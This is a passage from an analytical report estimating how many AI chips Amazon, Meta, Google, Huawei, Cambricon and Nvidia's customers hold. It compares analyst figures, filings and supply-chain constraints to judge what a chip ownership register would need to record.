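| 77.5 percent | 75 percent | 1.78 million |
| 70 percent | 60 percent | 2.46 million |

So even a perfect count of the chips at both campuses would have left the total uncertain by more than a million. After Amazon's announcement, Epoch AI wrote up this evidence, also allowing for errors in the campus counts, and got a median of 1.9 million with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure falls near the bottom of that interval, but Epoch AI already knew that figure, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would have worked in advance.

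Part of the overshoot probably came from overestimating how many Trainium2 chips Amazon had outside the two campuses. If Amazon's total is right, the campuses must have held about 74 percent of all Trainium2 chips, close to the highest share that Epoch AI considered plausible. The campus counts may also have been too high. Epoch AI estimated that about 750,000 chips were running there by mid-2025, but its revised delivery schedule, which spreads Amazon's 1.4 million chips over time, has only 750,000 Trainium2 chips delivered in total by then. That would leave none for other sites, even though Anthropic had Trainium capacity before most of the two campuses opened. The delivery schedule is too rough to prove that the campus counts were wrong.

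An older estimate based on packaging was much more accurate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's CoWoS allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024. The two years total 1.375 million, within 2 percent of Amazon's figure. The close match is probably partly luck, since a February forecast could easily have missed changes later in the year. But the packaging method did not require guessing how many chips were outside two campuses.

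### What Amazon counted

Amazon didn't say whether "landed" meant all chips delivered or only those already running. Epoch AI thinks "fully subscribed" suggests running chips, since customers were using all of them. If so, chips awaiting installation would be in addition to the 1.4 million. But they can hardly explain the whole difference from the original estimate, because Amazon would have needed another 1.1 million uninstalled chips.

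Amazon's figure is also uncertain because it probably covers its stock on February 5, not at the end of December. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025. At that pace, around 130,000 more would have arrived in the five weeks after New Year, so the year-end total could have been as low as 1.27 million. Because the other uncertainty could raise the total, Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggests an error of about 10 percent either way. A register could avoid the problem by choosing a date and asking Amazon for separate counts of chips received, installed and running.

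Amazon's accounts are a poor substitute for a count of its chips. The Trainium2 revenue it reports is rent from cloud customers, which depends on prices, usage and the number of chips. This revenue grew by 150 percent in the third quarter of 2025 as Project Rainier came online, but Amazon's stock of chips did not more than double in that quarter. SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2 cost Amazon about $4,000, so 1.4 million chips would have cost $5.6 billion. Amazon's published capital spending does not list that amount separately and also includes its warehouses.

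### Older and newer Trainium chips

Much less is known about Amazon's other AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates for the first Trainium and the related Inferentia chips in 2024 run from about 200,000 to 1 million. The low figure comes from a SemiAnalysis chart of relative production. The high figure is the research firm Omdia's estimate of all the chips Amazon deployed that year, 1.3 million, minus a few hundred thousand Trainium2 chips.

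Epoch AI doesn't consider this gap very important for measuring computing power. The older chips are about 30 percent as powerful as Trainium2, so even 1 million of them would make up only around 20 percent of the capacity of Amazon's in-house chips. But a register that has to list every device could be missing up to 800,000 chips.

Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. Amazon said in February that customers were running workloads on it but didn't say how many chips were in use. Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 in 2025, but many of these would have reached Amazon later, and Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its count. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Amazon's total shipments in the last quarter of 2025 as 221,000 H100-equivalents, against 976,000 for Google. If all of Amazon's were Trainium2, that would be about 330,000 chips. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million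 chips covers only Trainium2, so the arrival of Trainium3 makes such a count harder to keep up to date.

### MTIA, Maia and OpenAI's first chip

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, which could mean anything from 200,000 to nearly a million. According to Epoch AI, most of them are probably MTIA 100s and 200s, because the MTIA 300 had only just launched. Each of these older chips has a small fraction of an H100's computing power. As an illustration, 500,000 chips with a tenth of an H100's power each would add 50,000 H100-equivalents, at most about 0.25 percent of the world total, but a register of devices would need half a million entries to list them.

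Meta's payments to Broadcom allow a rough check on the phrase. If all $987 million it paid in 2024 had gone to MTIA chips at $2,700 each, the price Google paid for a TPU v5e, Meta would have received about 366,000 chips. The real price could be quite different, and some of the money may have bought other products. The older MTIA chips use no HBM, so an auditor couldn't check them against HBM shipments and would have to compare Meta's list with Broadcom's deliveries and TSMC's counts of logic dies.

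The newer MTIA chips may matter more. On Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, Tan said shipments of Meta's custom chips were growing, according to Constellation Research. CRN reports that Broadcom had also started shipping OpenAI's first chip. Neither report gives unit numbers. Broadcom's growing list of customers also makes the TPU count less reliable, because analysts can no longer assume that nearly all of its XPU revenue comes from Google.

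Microsoft has used its Maia chips to some degree but has published little about them. Epoch AI leaves both Maia and MTIA out of its ownership data because, it says, Microsoft and Meta make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. It estimates that all the designers missing from its sales database, including these two, probably account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. That is still up to about 2 million H100-equivalents, and any estimate of Microsoft's share depends almost entirely on what Microsoft is willing to disclose.

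### When TPUs leave Google

Through 2025, analysts counting TPUs could be fairly sure that Google owned them, because outside customers rented them through Google's cloud. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reports that Google then began selling complete systems to other companies. It puts Anthropic's demand at 1 million TPUs or more and names Meta as another large customer. Some of the TPUs counted in Anthropic's demand may be rentals, since it was already using TPUs through Google's cloud.

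Anthropic's purchases are the best documented. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking who owns AI chips, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPU v7s through Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI assumes that few or none arrived before the end of 2025, because Broadcom's executives discussed orders but not deliveries in December. In March 2026 Tan said that Broadcom was "off to a very good start" on supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPU capacity that year.

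Outsiders can estimate the number of chips in Anthropic's orders from either the money or the electrical power, but the two methods give very different results. At the $12,000 Google pays per TPU, $21 billion would buy 1.75 million. Epoch AI instead starts from the gigawatt of power. It estimates that each TPU v7 needs about 1,700 watts, including the other computing equipment around it, which gives roughly 600,000 chips. If the $21 billion covers those 600,000 chips, Anthropic is paying about $35,000 for each, nearly three times Google's price. The most likely explanation is that the orders include racks, networking and other equipment. They may also cover more than one gigawatt, or Anthropic may pay more than Google for the chips themselves.

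What Tan meant by a gigawatt is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes he meant the power used by the computing equipment. If he counted only the chips' rated power of 960 watts each, the number of chips would be about 1.04 million. If he meant the whole facility, including cooling, it would be closer to 520,000. Invoices that listed the number of chips would settle both questions.

Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own between 10 and 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026, based partly on forecasts of more than 4 million for the year. That total now looks high, because Epoch AI later estimated that Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million in the second and third quarters combined. Reaching 4 million would require another 2.7 million from the other two quarters. If the year's total were 3 million, Anthropic's 600,000 would be 20 percent. An investigator who assigned every TPU to Google would then have the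 wrong owner for one new chip in five, before counting sales to anyone else.

It may be hard to tell who owns Anthropic's chips even once they have been found. Epoch AI thinks the order is linked to a data center that the cloud company Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, and calls the ownership structure complicated. CRN reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed a first $35 billion round of financing for the 1-gigawatt project in June 2026. If a financing company holds legal title to the chips, Broadcom's invoices, Fluidstack's site records and Anthropic's own list could each show a different company for the same TPU. A register would need separate entries for the legal owner, the operator of the building and the user.

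After Google or Broadcom sells a TPU system, Google may also not know where it is, because the buyer can install it outside Google's data centers and may move it later. While TPUs stayed in those data centers, Google's records should have covered every chip, including those rented to customers. Its records would still cover any TPUs that it owned but kept in another company's building, although an inspector would need that company's permission to check the chips.

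Much larger deliveries should begin in 2027. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. At 1,700 watts each, that would be enough for about 2 million TPU v7s, though newer generations will use different amounts of power. The announcement promised Anthropic access, which could mean buying or renting the chips. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* adds that Anthropic can use the capacity only if its business continues to do well. If it doesn't, Google or Broadcom could supply the chips to someone else, so a register should list them under Anthropic only once there are delivery records.

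## Counting chips from Chinese designers

Most of the records used so far come from companies outside China and contain much less information about Chinese AI chips. CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank, notes that US export controls bar Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made overseas. The designers therefore depend on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry. Huawei, the largest of these designers, is not publicly traded and does not report how many Ascend chips it sells. Many Ascends also contain foreign parts that Huawei stockpiled, and a foreign auditor would probably need the Chinese government's permission to see when those parts went into chips.

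Epoch AI's estimates of wafer, packaging and memory use leave out Chinese designers. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's sales by combining other analysts' figures instead of building its own model. It has better data for Cambricon, a smaller designer listed in Shanghai, whose annual report gives the number of chips made and sold.

### Huawei in 2024 and 2025

Huawei sold two main AI chips in these years. The Ascend 910B has one large logic die, and the 910C joins two of these dies in one package.

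| Year | Estimate from | 910B | 910C | All Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36Kr | 400,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | Bernstein | 450,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 507,000 |
| 2024 | Financial Times | 200,000 | – | – |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| 2025 | Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |
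| 2025 | IDC | – | – | 812,000 |

The IDC figure comes from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Epoch AI settles on about 450,000 Ascends for 2024 and 800,000 for 2025, giving more weight to SemiAnalysis because that firm explains its estimate in far more detail than the others. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of China's computing capacity used the figure of 200,000 for the 910B in 2024, half of what Epoch AI now assumes.

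For 2025, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein disagree more about computing capacity than about the number of chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a 910B equals about 0.35 H100s and a 910C about 0.77. At those rates, Bernstein's 700,000 chips come to 390,000 H100-equivalents and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 to 550,000. SemiAnalysis's figure is 15 percent higher in chips but over 40 percent higher in capacity because it includes more 910Cs.

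The estimates differ partly because they cover different chips. Bloomberg's 300,000 is for the 910C alone. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's 200,000 may cover only chips from China's own supply chain. That could mean chips with logic dies from SMIC, though some would still need foreign HBM, because China made too little in 2025 for 200,000 Ascends. In that case, 200,000 and 805,000 could both be right, with TSMC dies in the other 605,000. Patel and colleagues think 200,000 is far too low because SMIC could make many more dies than that.

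Some published figures also count dies instead of chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, which carries Bloomberg's report, says Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. This projection and the one for 2025 rely on Huawei's own yield assumptions and include dies already in its inventory. A die made in 2024 could therefore appear in a production figure for 2026.

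Huawei's own statements help only a little. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that by Huawei's estimate Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that Huawei gave no sales figures to support the claim. Huawei also said it had deployed over 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each was a CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 linked chips, they held at least 384,000 910Cs. That minimum covers all years up to September 2026, so it doesn't disprove the Commerce Department's 200,000 for 2025, since Huawei could have delivered the rest in other years.

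### The dies from TSMC

Huawei got much of its logic from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that placed the orders. The Japan Times (2025) carried a Reuters report that the US Commerce Department was investigating these orders. In the same report, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million.

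No government or company has published a count, so outsiders can only estimate 2 million to 3 million dies. The reported spending doesn't narrow that range. Epoch AI, in a study of Huawei's production, reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. If each wafer cost $10,000, an assumption for illustration, Huawei would have received 50,000 wafers, enough for about 4 million dies. Two million good dies would mean a yield of 50 percent, and 2.9 million would mean about 72 percent. Both yields are possible. TSMC should be able to determine the exact number from its lot and test records.

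Analysts were slow to see how important these dies were. In late 2024, SemiAnalysis described Huawei's TSMC supply as thousands of wafers, a low volume compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had run for the Ascend. A year later, Patel and colleagues at the same firm wrote that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. By their figures, Huawei's chips in those two years contained about 2 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed 2.5 million, which the TSMC dies alone could have covered.

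### What the foreign parts allow

Every Ascend 910B or 910C needs both logic dies and HBM, so a stock of either part limits how many chips Huawei could have made from it. A 910B has four 16 GB memory stacks, and a 910C, with 128 GB of memory, would need eight. The 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly sent to China in December 2024 would thus be enough for:

7 million ÷ 4 = 1.75 million 910Bs, or 7 million ÷ 8 = 875,000 910Cs

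The table does the same for the other reported stocks. The last two columns are alternatives, because a part can go into only one chip.

| Foreign part | Quantity | Most 910Bs | Most 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, CSIS | 2 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| TSMC dies, SemiAnalysis | 2.9 million | 2.9 million | 1.45 million |
| HBM stacks, December 2024 | 7 million | 1.75 million | 875,000 |
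| HBM stacks, all foreign supply | 13 million | 3.25 million | 1.63 million |

The die limits apply only to chips with TSMC logic, since SMIC was also making dies. The memory limit is firmer because Huawei had almost no Chinese-made HBM before 2026.

These limits are ceilings and can be far above the real count. Some parts are wasted in packaging. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* reports CSIS's conversion of 2 million dies into 1 million 910Cs, but Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* takes a figure of about 750,000 from the same study, which is what would remain if a quarter of the packages failed. Other parts may be in storage or in another designer's chips. SemiAnalysis's estimates for 2024 and 2025 would have used about 10 million stacks at an 80 percent packaging yield, which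 fits within the 13 million, but an output a quarter as large would fit too. The ceiling could rule out an estimate that is far too high, but it can't distinguish between 200,000 and 800,000 chips a year.

Epoch AI tries to get from the ceiling to the stock that remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks and that 80 percent of its packages worked. It then subtracts the memory used in late 2024 and 2025 for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs:

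Received: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB

Used: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB

Left: 45 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB = 280,000 more 910Cs

The remainder is sensitive to both assumptions. It would be about 410,000 chips with a packaging yield of 90 percent, and 150,000 if Huawei had received only 70 percent of the stacks. Like Epoch AI's packaging and memory figures, this calculation can't be used to check the chip count it starts from.

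### SMIC's output

Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Outsiders don't know how many of these wafers carry Ascend dies. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors and Cambricon's chips on similar processes, and phone processors have been the better business because small dies are easier to make.

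Yield is even harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good 7 nm dies from a wafer than TSMC does, without giving a percentage. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with a phone chip of 137 square millimeters, which it supposes has a yield of 70 percent. If defects fall at random, the yield of a larger die follows from:

Yield = e^(−defects per square centimeter × die area)

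A 70 percent yield on the phone chip implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that rate, only 18 percent of the 665-square-millimeter dies made for the 910C would work. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank the two logic dies to about 400 square millimeters each, and 35 percent of those would work. The table shows the resulting number of chips per wafer, before packaging losses, for phone-chip yields of 70 and 80 percent.

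| Chip | Chips per wafer, phone-chip yield 70% | Chips per wafer, phone-chip yield 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 7 | 14 |
| Ascend 950 | 25 | 37 |

None of these figures is a measured SMIC yield, but they show that a wafer total alone is a poor guide to the number of chips. If SMIC gave Huawei's AI chips a tenth of its late-2025 capacity for a year, that would be 54,000 wafers, which could hold the logic for anywhere from 380,000 910Cs to 2 million 950s.

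Many good dies may also not have been made into chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had memory for. Elsewhere in the same report, they estimate that all the available logic would have been enough for 1.175 million Ascends. Production time also complicates the count. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, so a wafer started in May 2026 would not be a chip until 2027.

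SMIC's lot records would resolve most of this. But Huawei is also building factories. Patel and colleagues cite reporting that these factories could together out-produce SMIC. If Huawei both designs a chip and makes its dies, an auditor can no longer compare one company's orders with another's deliveries.

### Huawei in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100-equivalents. It calculates the total from the memory available for each chip.

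| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Remaining foreign stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 910C figure is higher than the 280,000 calculated above because Epoch AI assumes that smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

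The Wall Street Journal also reported 1.5 million chips, but this gives Epoch AI's estimate only limited support, because the newspaper's figure is what Huawei expects to ship and half of Epoch AI's comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR. Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million for 2026 counts dies rather than chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* says the plan included about 600,000 910Cs, which would use 1.2 million of those dies at two per chip. The 950 also has two logic dies, so Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need about 3 million dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's figure.

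In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026, because CXMT could make only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM is similar, but the 950PR avoids the shortage, so a count based on HBM would miss half of the Ascends made in 2026.

The estimate for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. SemiAnalysis expects the wafers that CXMT starts for HBM to increase from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, these two assumptions cut the estimated number of Ascends with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Epoch AI also assumes that the 950DT ships with 96 GB of memory. If it shipped with 144 GB, the other version Huawei lists, the same memory supply would be enough for 160,000 chips instead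 of 240,000.

### Cambricon and the smaller designers

Cambricon made 127,673 chips and sold 117,436, according to its 2025 annual report. These totals cover all its products, including small "edge" chips for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI uses revenue to separate the edge chips from the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip.

It starts with 2024. The growth rates in the annual report imply that Cambricon made 25,042 chips that year and sold 38,943. Epoch AI takes the first number as sales of the 590, which leaves 13,901 edge chips. Edge revenue was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip. In 2025 it was 3.39 million yuan:

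Edge chips sold = 3.39 million yuan ÷ 471 yuan = about 7,200

Siyuan 590s sold = 117,436 − 7,200 = about 110,200

The 2024 step is uncertain because the 25,042 chips made that year could include edge chips, and Cambricon clearly sold some chips it had made earlier. However, outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s support the result. An error in this step would also change the 2025 count little, leaving it far more precise than any estimate of Huawei's output. The count would be about 103,000 590s if edge chips had sold for half as much on average, and about 114,000 if they had sold for twice as much.

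A register would also need to include the chips Cambricon had not sold. Cambricon made about 10,200 more chips than it sold in 2025, but the annual totals don't separate 590s from edge chips. The difference is negligible for capacity. Epoch AI rates a Siyuan 590 at 0.26 H100s, so all 110,200 chips are equivalent to fewer than 29,000 H100s.

Bloomberg reports that Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, of which up to 300,000 would be the 590 and its successor, the 690. Tom's Hardware notes that meeting this target depends on getting more wafers from SMIC, which also has to supply Huawei, and on finding enough HBM.

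Epoch AI's sales database covers only Huawei and Cambricon, so it omits over 700,000 of the 1.65 million AI cards that IDC estimates Chinese companies shipped in 2025. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000 and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000, the same as Cambricon. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* lists 83,000 from Hygon, 66,000 from MetaX and 49,000 from Iluvatar CoreX.

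Some of those cards may not belong in a register of industrial chips. The same table lists 2.2 million Nvidia cards in China in 2025, but Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales that spring would amount to only about 400,000 chips. Smuggling could explain some of the difference, but IDC probably counts weaker cards too. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* counts only "high-end" cloud chips and forecasts 2.123 million from Chinese companies in 2026, up 136 percent. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's total for Chinese companies. If Huawei made 800,000 of them, all the other companies together made only 100,000, fewer than Cambricon's sales of the Siyuan 590 alone. DIGITIMES must therefore estimate fewer chips for Huawei or use a definition that excludes some of the other companies' chips.

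## Tracing chips from vendor to owner

Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales figures don't show who owns the chips now. Both companies sell merchant chips, which any customer can buy, subject to export controls. These chips usually pass through a distributor or server assembler before reaching a cloud company or other purchaser. Sometimes a leasing or financing company buys the finished server instead and rents it to the cloud company.

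### Direct and indirect customers

Nvidia distinguishes between direct customers, which it bills, and indirect customers, which buy through direct customers. The direct customers described in Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) include distributors, server makers and system integrators, as well as cloud companies and AI developers. The company on an invoice could therefore be the chips' owner or an intermediary.

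Nvidia's three largest direct customers accounted for 21, 17 and 16 percent of its revenue in the quarter ending in April 2026, or 54 percent together. Two quarters later, the top three accounted for 14, 11 and 11 percent, or 36 percent together, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia doesn't name these customers, but TechSpot's *Nearly 40% of Nvidia's revenue tied to two mystery customers, filing shows* gives the manufacturers Foxconn and Quanta as examples of possible direct customers. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that more companies owned the chips, since the same cloud companies may have ordered from more assemblers.

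Direct and indirect shares also overlap. In the quarter ending in July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 23 and 16 percent of revenue. Two indirect customers, which bought mainly through those two, accounted for more than 10 percent each. Adding all four shares would give at least 59 percent and count many of the same chips twice.

Nvidia estimates its sales to indirect customers from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of its revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. Nvidia attributed 76 percent of these customers' data-center purchases to end customers in the United States and Europe. An auditor could ask for the data behind this estimate, but server assemblers' delivery records should be more reliable because they know where they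 sent each server.

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to an assembler, which may be weeks before the final customer receives a server. In late 2025 it sold about 80,000 chips a week, based on the quarterly rate of about 1.04 million calculated earlier. If all of these went through assemblers, each week of assembly and shipping would add 80,000 chips to the number sold but not yet received by final customers. Epoch AI does not adjust for this delay, so it assigns these chips to their expected owners too early.

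### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Invoices can also be misleading about where chips went. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025 by customers' billing location, but less than 2 percent by shipments, according to NBC Miami. A Singaporean minister said physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to October 2024 (Heijmans, 2025). By the July 2025 quarter, Singapore's share of billing had reached 22 percent. In a filing quoted by Wccftech, Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to "centralize invoicing" and that the products almost always went elsewhere.

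Later in 2025 Nvidia switched from reporting revenue by billing location to reporting it by the location of customers' headquarters, and recalculated earlier years. The table compares the new figures for fiscal 2025 with the older ones in Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. Bullfincher doesn't say how it assigns revenue to regions, but its Singapore figure is 18 percent of total revenue, the same as the share billed to Singapore.

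| Region, fiscal 2025 | By billing location | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in "Other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Nvidia earned $4.4 billion from companies headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China, regardless of where it billed them. So at least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion it billed in Singapore came from companies headquartered in those three places.

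A customer's headquarters doesn't reliably show where its chips went either. In the quarter ending in April 2026, Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-center products to China but earned $4.55 billion from customers headquartered there. Some of this money probably came from gaming products, and some may have paid for chips in Chinese companies' data centers abroad. An auditor would need the delivery addresses. Nvidia must have at least some of them, because it could calculate the share of its revenue that came from products shipped to Singapore.

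### Dividing sales among the largest buyers

To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with the company's statements about its biggest customers. In early and mid-2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-center revenue to "large cloud service providers," which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, including their purchases through assemblers. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over half to its top five cloud providers and hyperscalers, a group that also includes Meta. On Epoch AI's reading, the big buyers' share had fallen, but an investigator who missed the change of category would think it had stayed the same.

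Nvidia doesn't break down its data-center revenue by company, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue. Omdia estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024, and Epoch AI converted those numbers into revenue shares. It then averaged the two sets of shares and divided by 0.88 to get shares of data-center revenue, which was about 88 percent of Nvidia's total. For Meta, the average was 9.5 percent of total revenue, or about 11 percent of data-center revenue.

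| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI, share of data-center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI, same share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 5% | 7–8% |

Omdia's totals may cover only part of 2024, so its ratios between companies are more useful than its counts. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 50 percent more than Omdia's figure for the company. That would be about 12.5 percent of all the Hoppers sold in 2024, but Meta never confirmed that it had met the plan.

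The 2025 shares needed more judgment because Epoch AI had no newer analysts' estimates for most of that year. It checked the shares against the companies' capital spending. Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's data-center revenue in the nearly matching fiscal year was $193.7 billion. An 11 percent share of that revenue would have equaled 30 percent of Meta's capital spending, and a 13 percent share would have equaled 35 percent. Both are plausible, but Epoch AI chose 13 percent because a constant 11 percent would imply that Meta spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia products in 2025 than in 2024, even though AI was probably driving the growth in its spending. A separate model based directly on capital spending gave 11 percent for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft. Each percentage point of Nvidia's compute revenue that year would have bought nearly 40,000 B300s, so Meta's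 count could easily be wrong by tens of thousands of chips.

Capital spending is also a useful check for Oracle, which leases its buildings and says that the "vast majority" of its spending goes to equipment. It is less useful for Google, which spends heavily on TPUs and their data centers, and for Amazon, whose total includes warehouses. For these two, Epoch AI relies instead on press reports that each placed Blackwell orders worth at least $10 billion. It considers either company unlikely to have had a share as low as 5 percent or as high as 15 percent in 2025.

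### A later check on the total

In May 2026, after Epoch AI had written up its method, Nvidia began reporting "Hyperscale" revenue separately. Nvidia defines this as sales to public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The table combines figures from Nvidia, Tom's Hardware and Libnanews.

| Quarter ending | Data-center revenue | Hyperscale revenue | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
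| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | $17.6 billion | 45% |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $35.1 billion | 69% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $33.8 billion | 54% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $37.9 billion | 50% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $48.7 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $60.1 billion | 56% |

The April 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's reading of the earlier statements. Nvidia had said large cloud providers accounted for just under half of data-center revenue in that quarter, and Epoch AI assumed this category excluded Meta. Adding Meta should have pushed the share well above 50 percent, but the new category comes to only 45 percent. Either the old category already included Meta or the new one leaves out some sales that the old one covered.

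Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year agrees better with the table. Hyperscale customers accounted for 57 percent of revenue across the table's first three quarters, and Epoch AI had estimated over 55 percent for the five companies. These figures are fairly close, though Nvidia hasn't listed the companies in the new category. The timing is less certain. If the sharp rise in late 2025 is real, an inventory dated June 2025 would assign too many chips to the hyperscalers.

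### Correcting for discounts

Revenue shares slightly understate how many chips the hyperscalers own, because large customers pay less per chip. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay around 5 to 10 percent less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. If d is the discount and h the hyperscalers' share of the market, the average price is the full price multiplied by (1 − h×d). The hyperscalers pay the full price multiplied by (1 − d). Dividing the average by the hyperscalers' price shows how many more chips they get per dollar than the average buyer:

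Correction = (1 − h×d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 0.5, the two ends of the discount range give:

d = 0.05: 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026

d = 0.10: 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056

If Nvidia sold 1 million chips and the hyperscalers provided half the revenue, the hyperscalers would have received about 513,000 to 528,000 chips instead of 500,000. Other buyers would have received that many fewer, since the correction doesn't change total sales. Epoch AI excludes the weaker chips designed for China when it applies the hyperscalers' shares, because US companies have no need for them.

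### The quarter without a full breakdown

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own around 60 percent of the total computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns at least 3 percent. CoreWeave, a cloud company that publishes figures on its own fleet, is probably the largest owner after the hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates official sales to China separately. Roughly a quarter of the Nvidia capacity remains, and Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive list of its owners. The world stock of AI chips totaled 15 million H100-equivalents in early January 2026. If Nvidia accounts for two-thirds of that stock, the remaining quarter of its capacity is about 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

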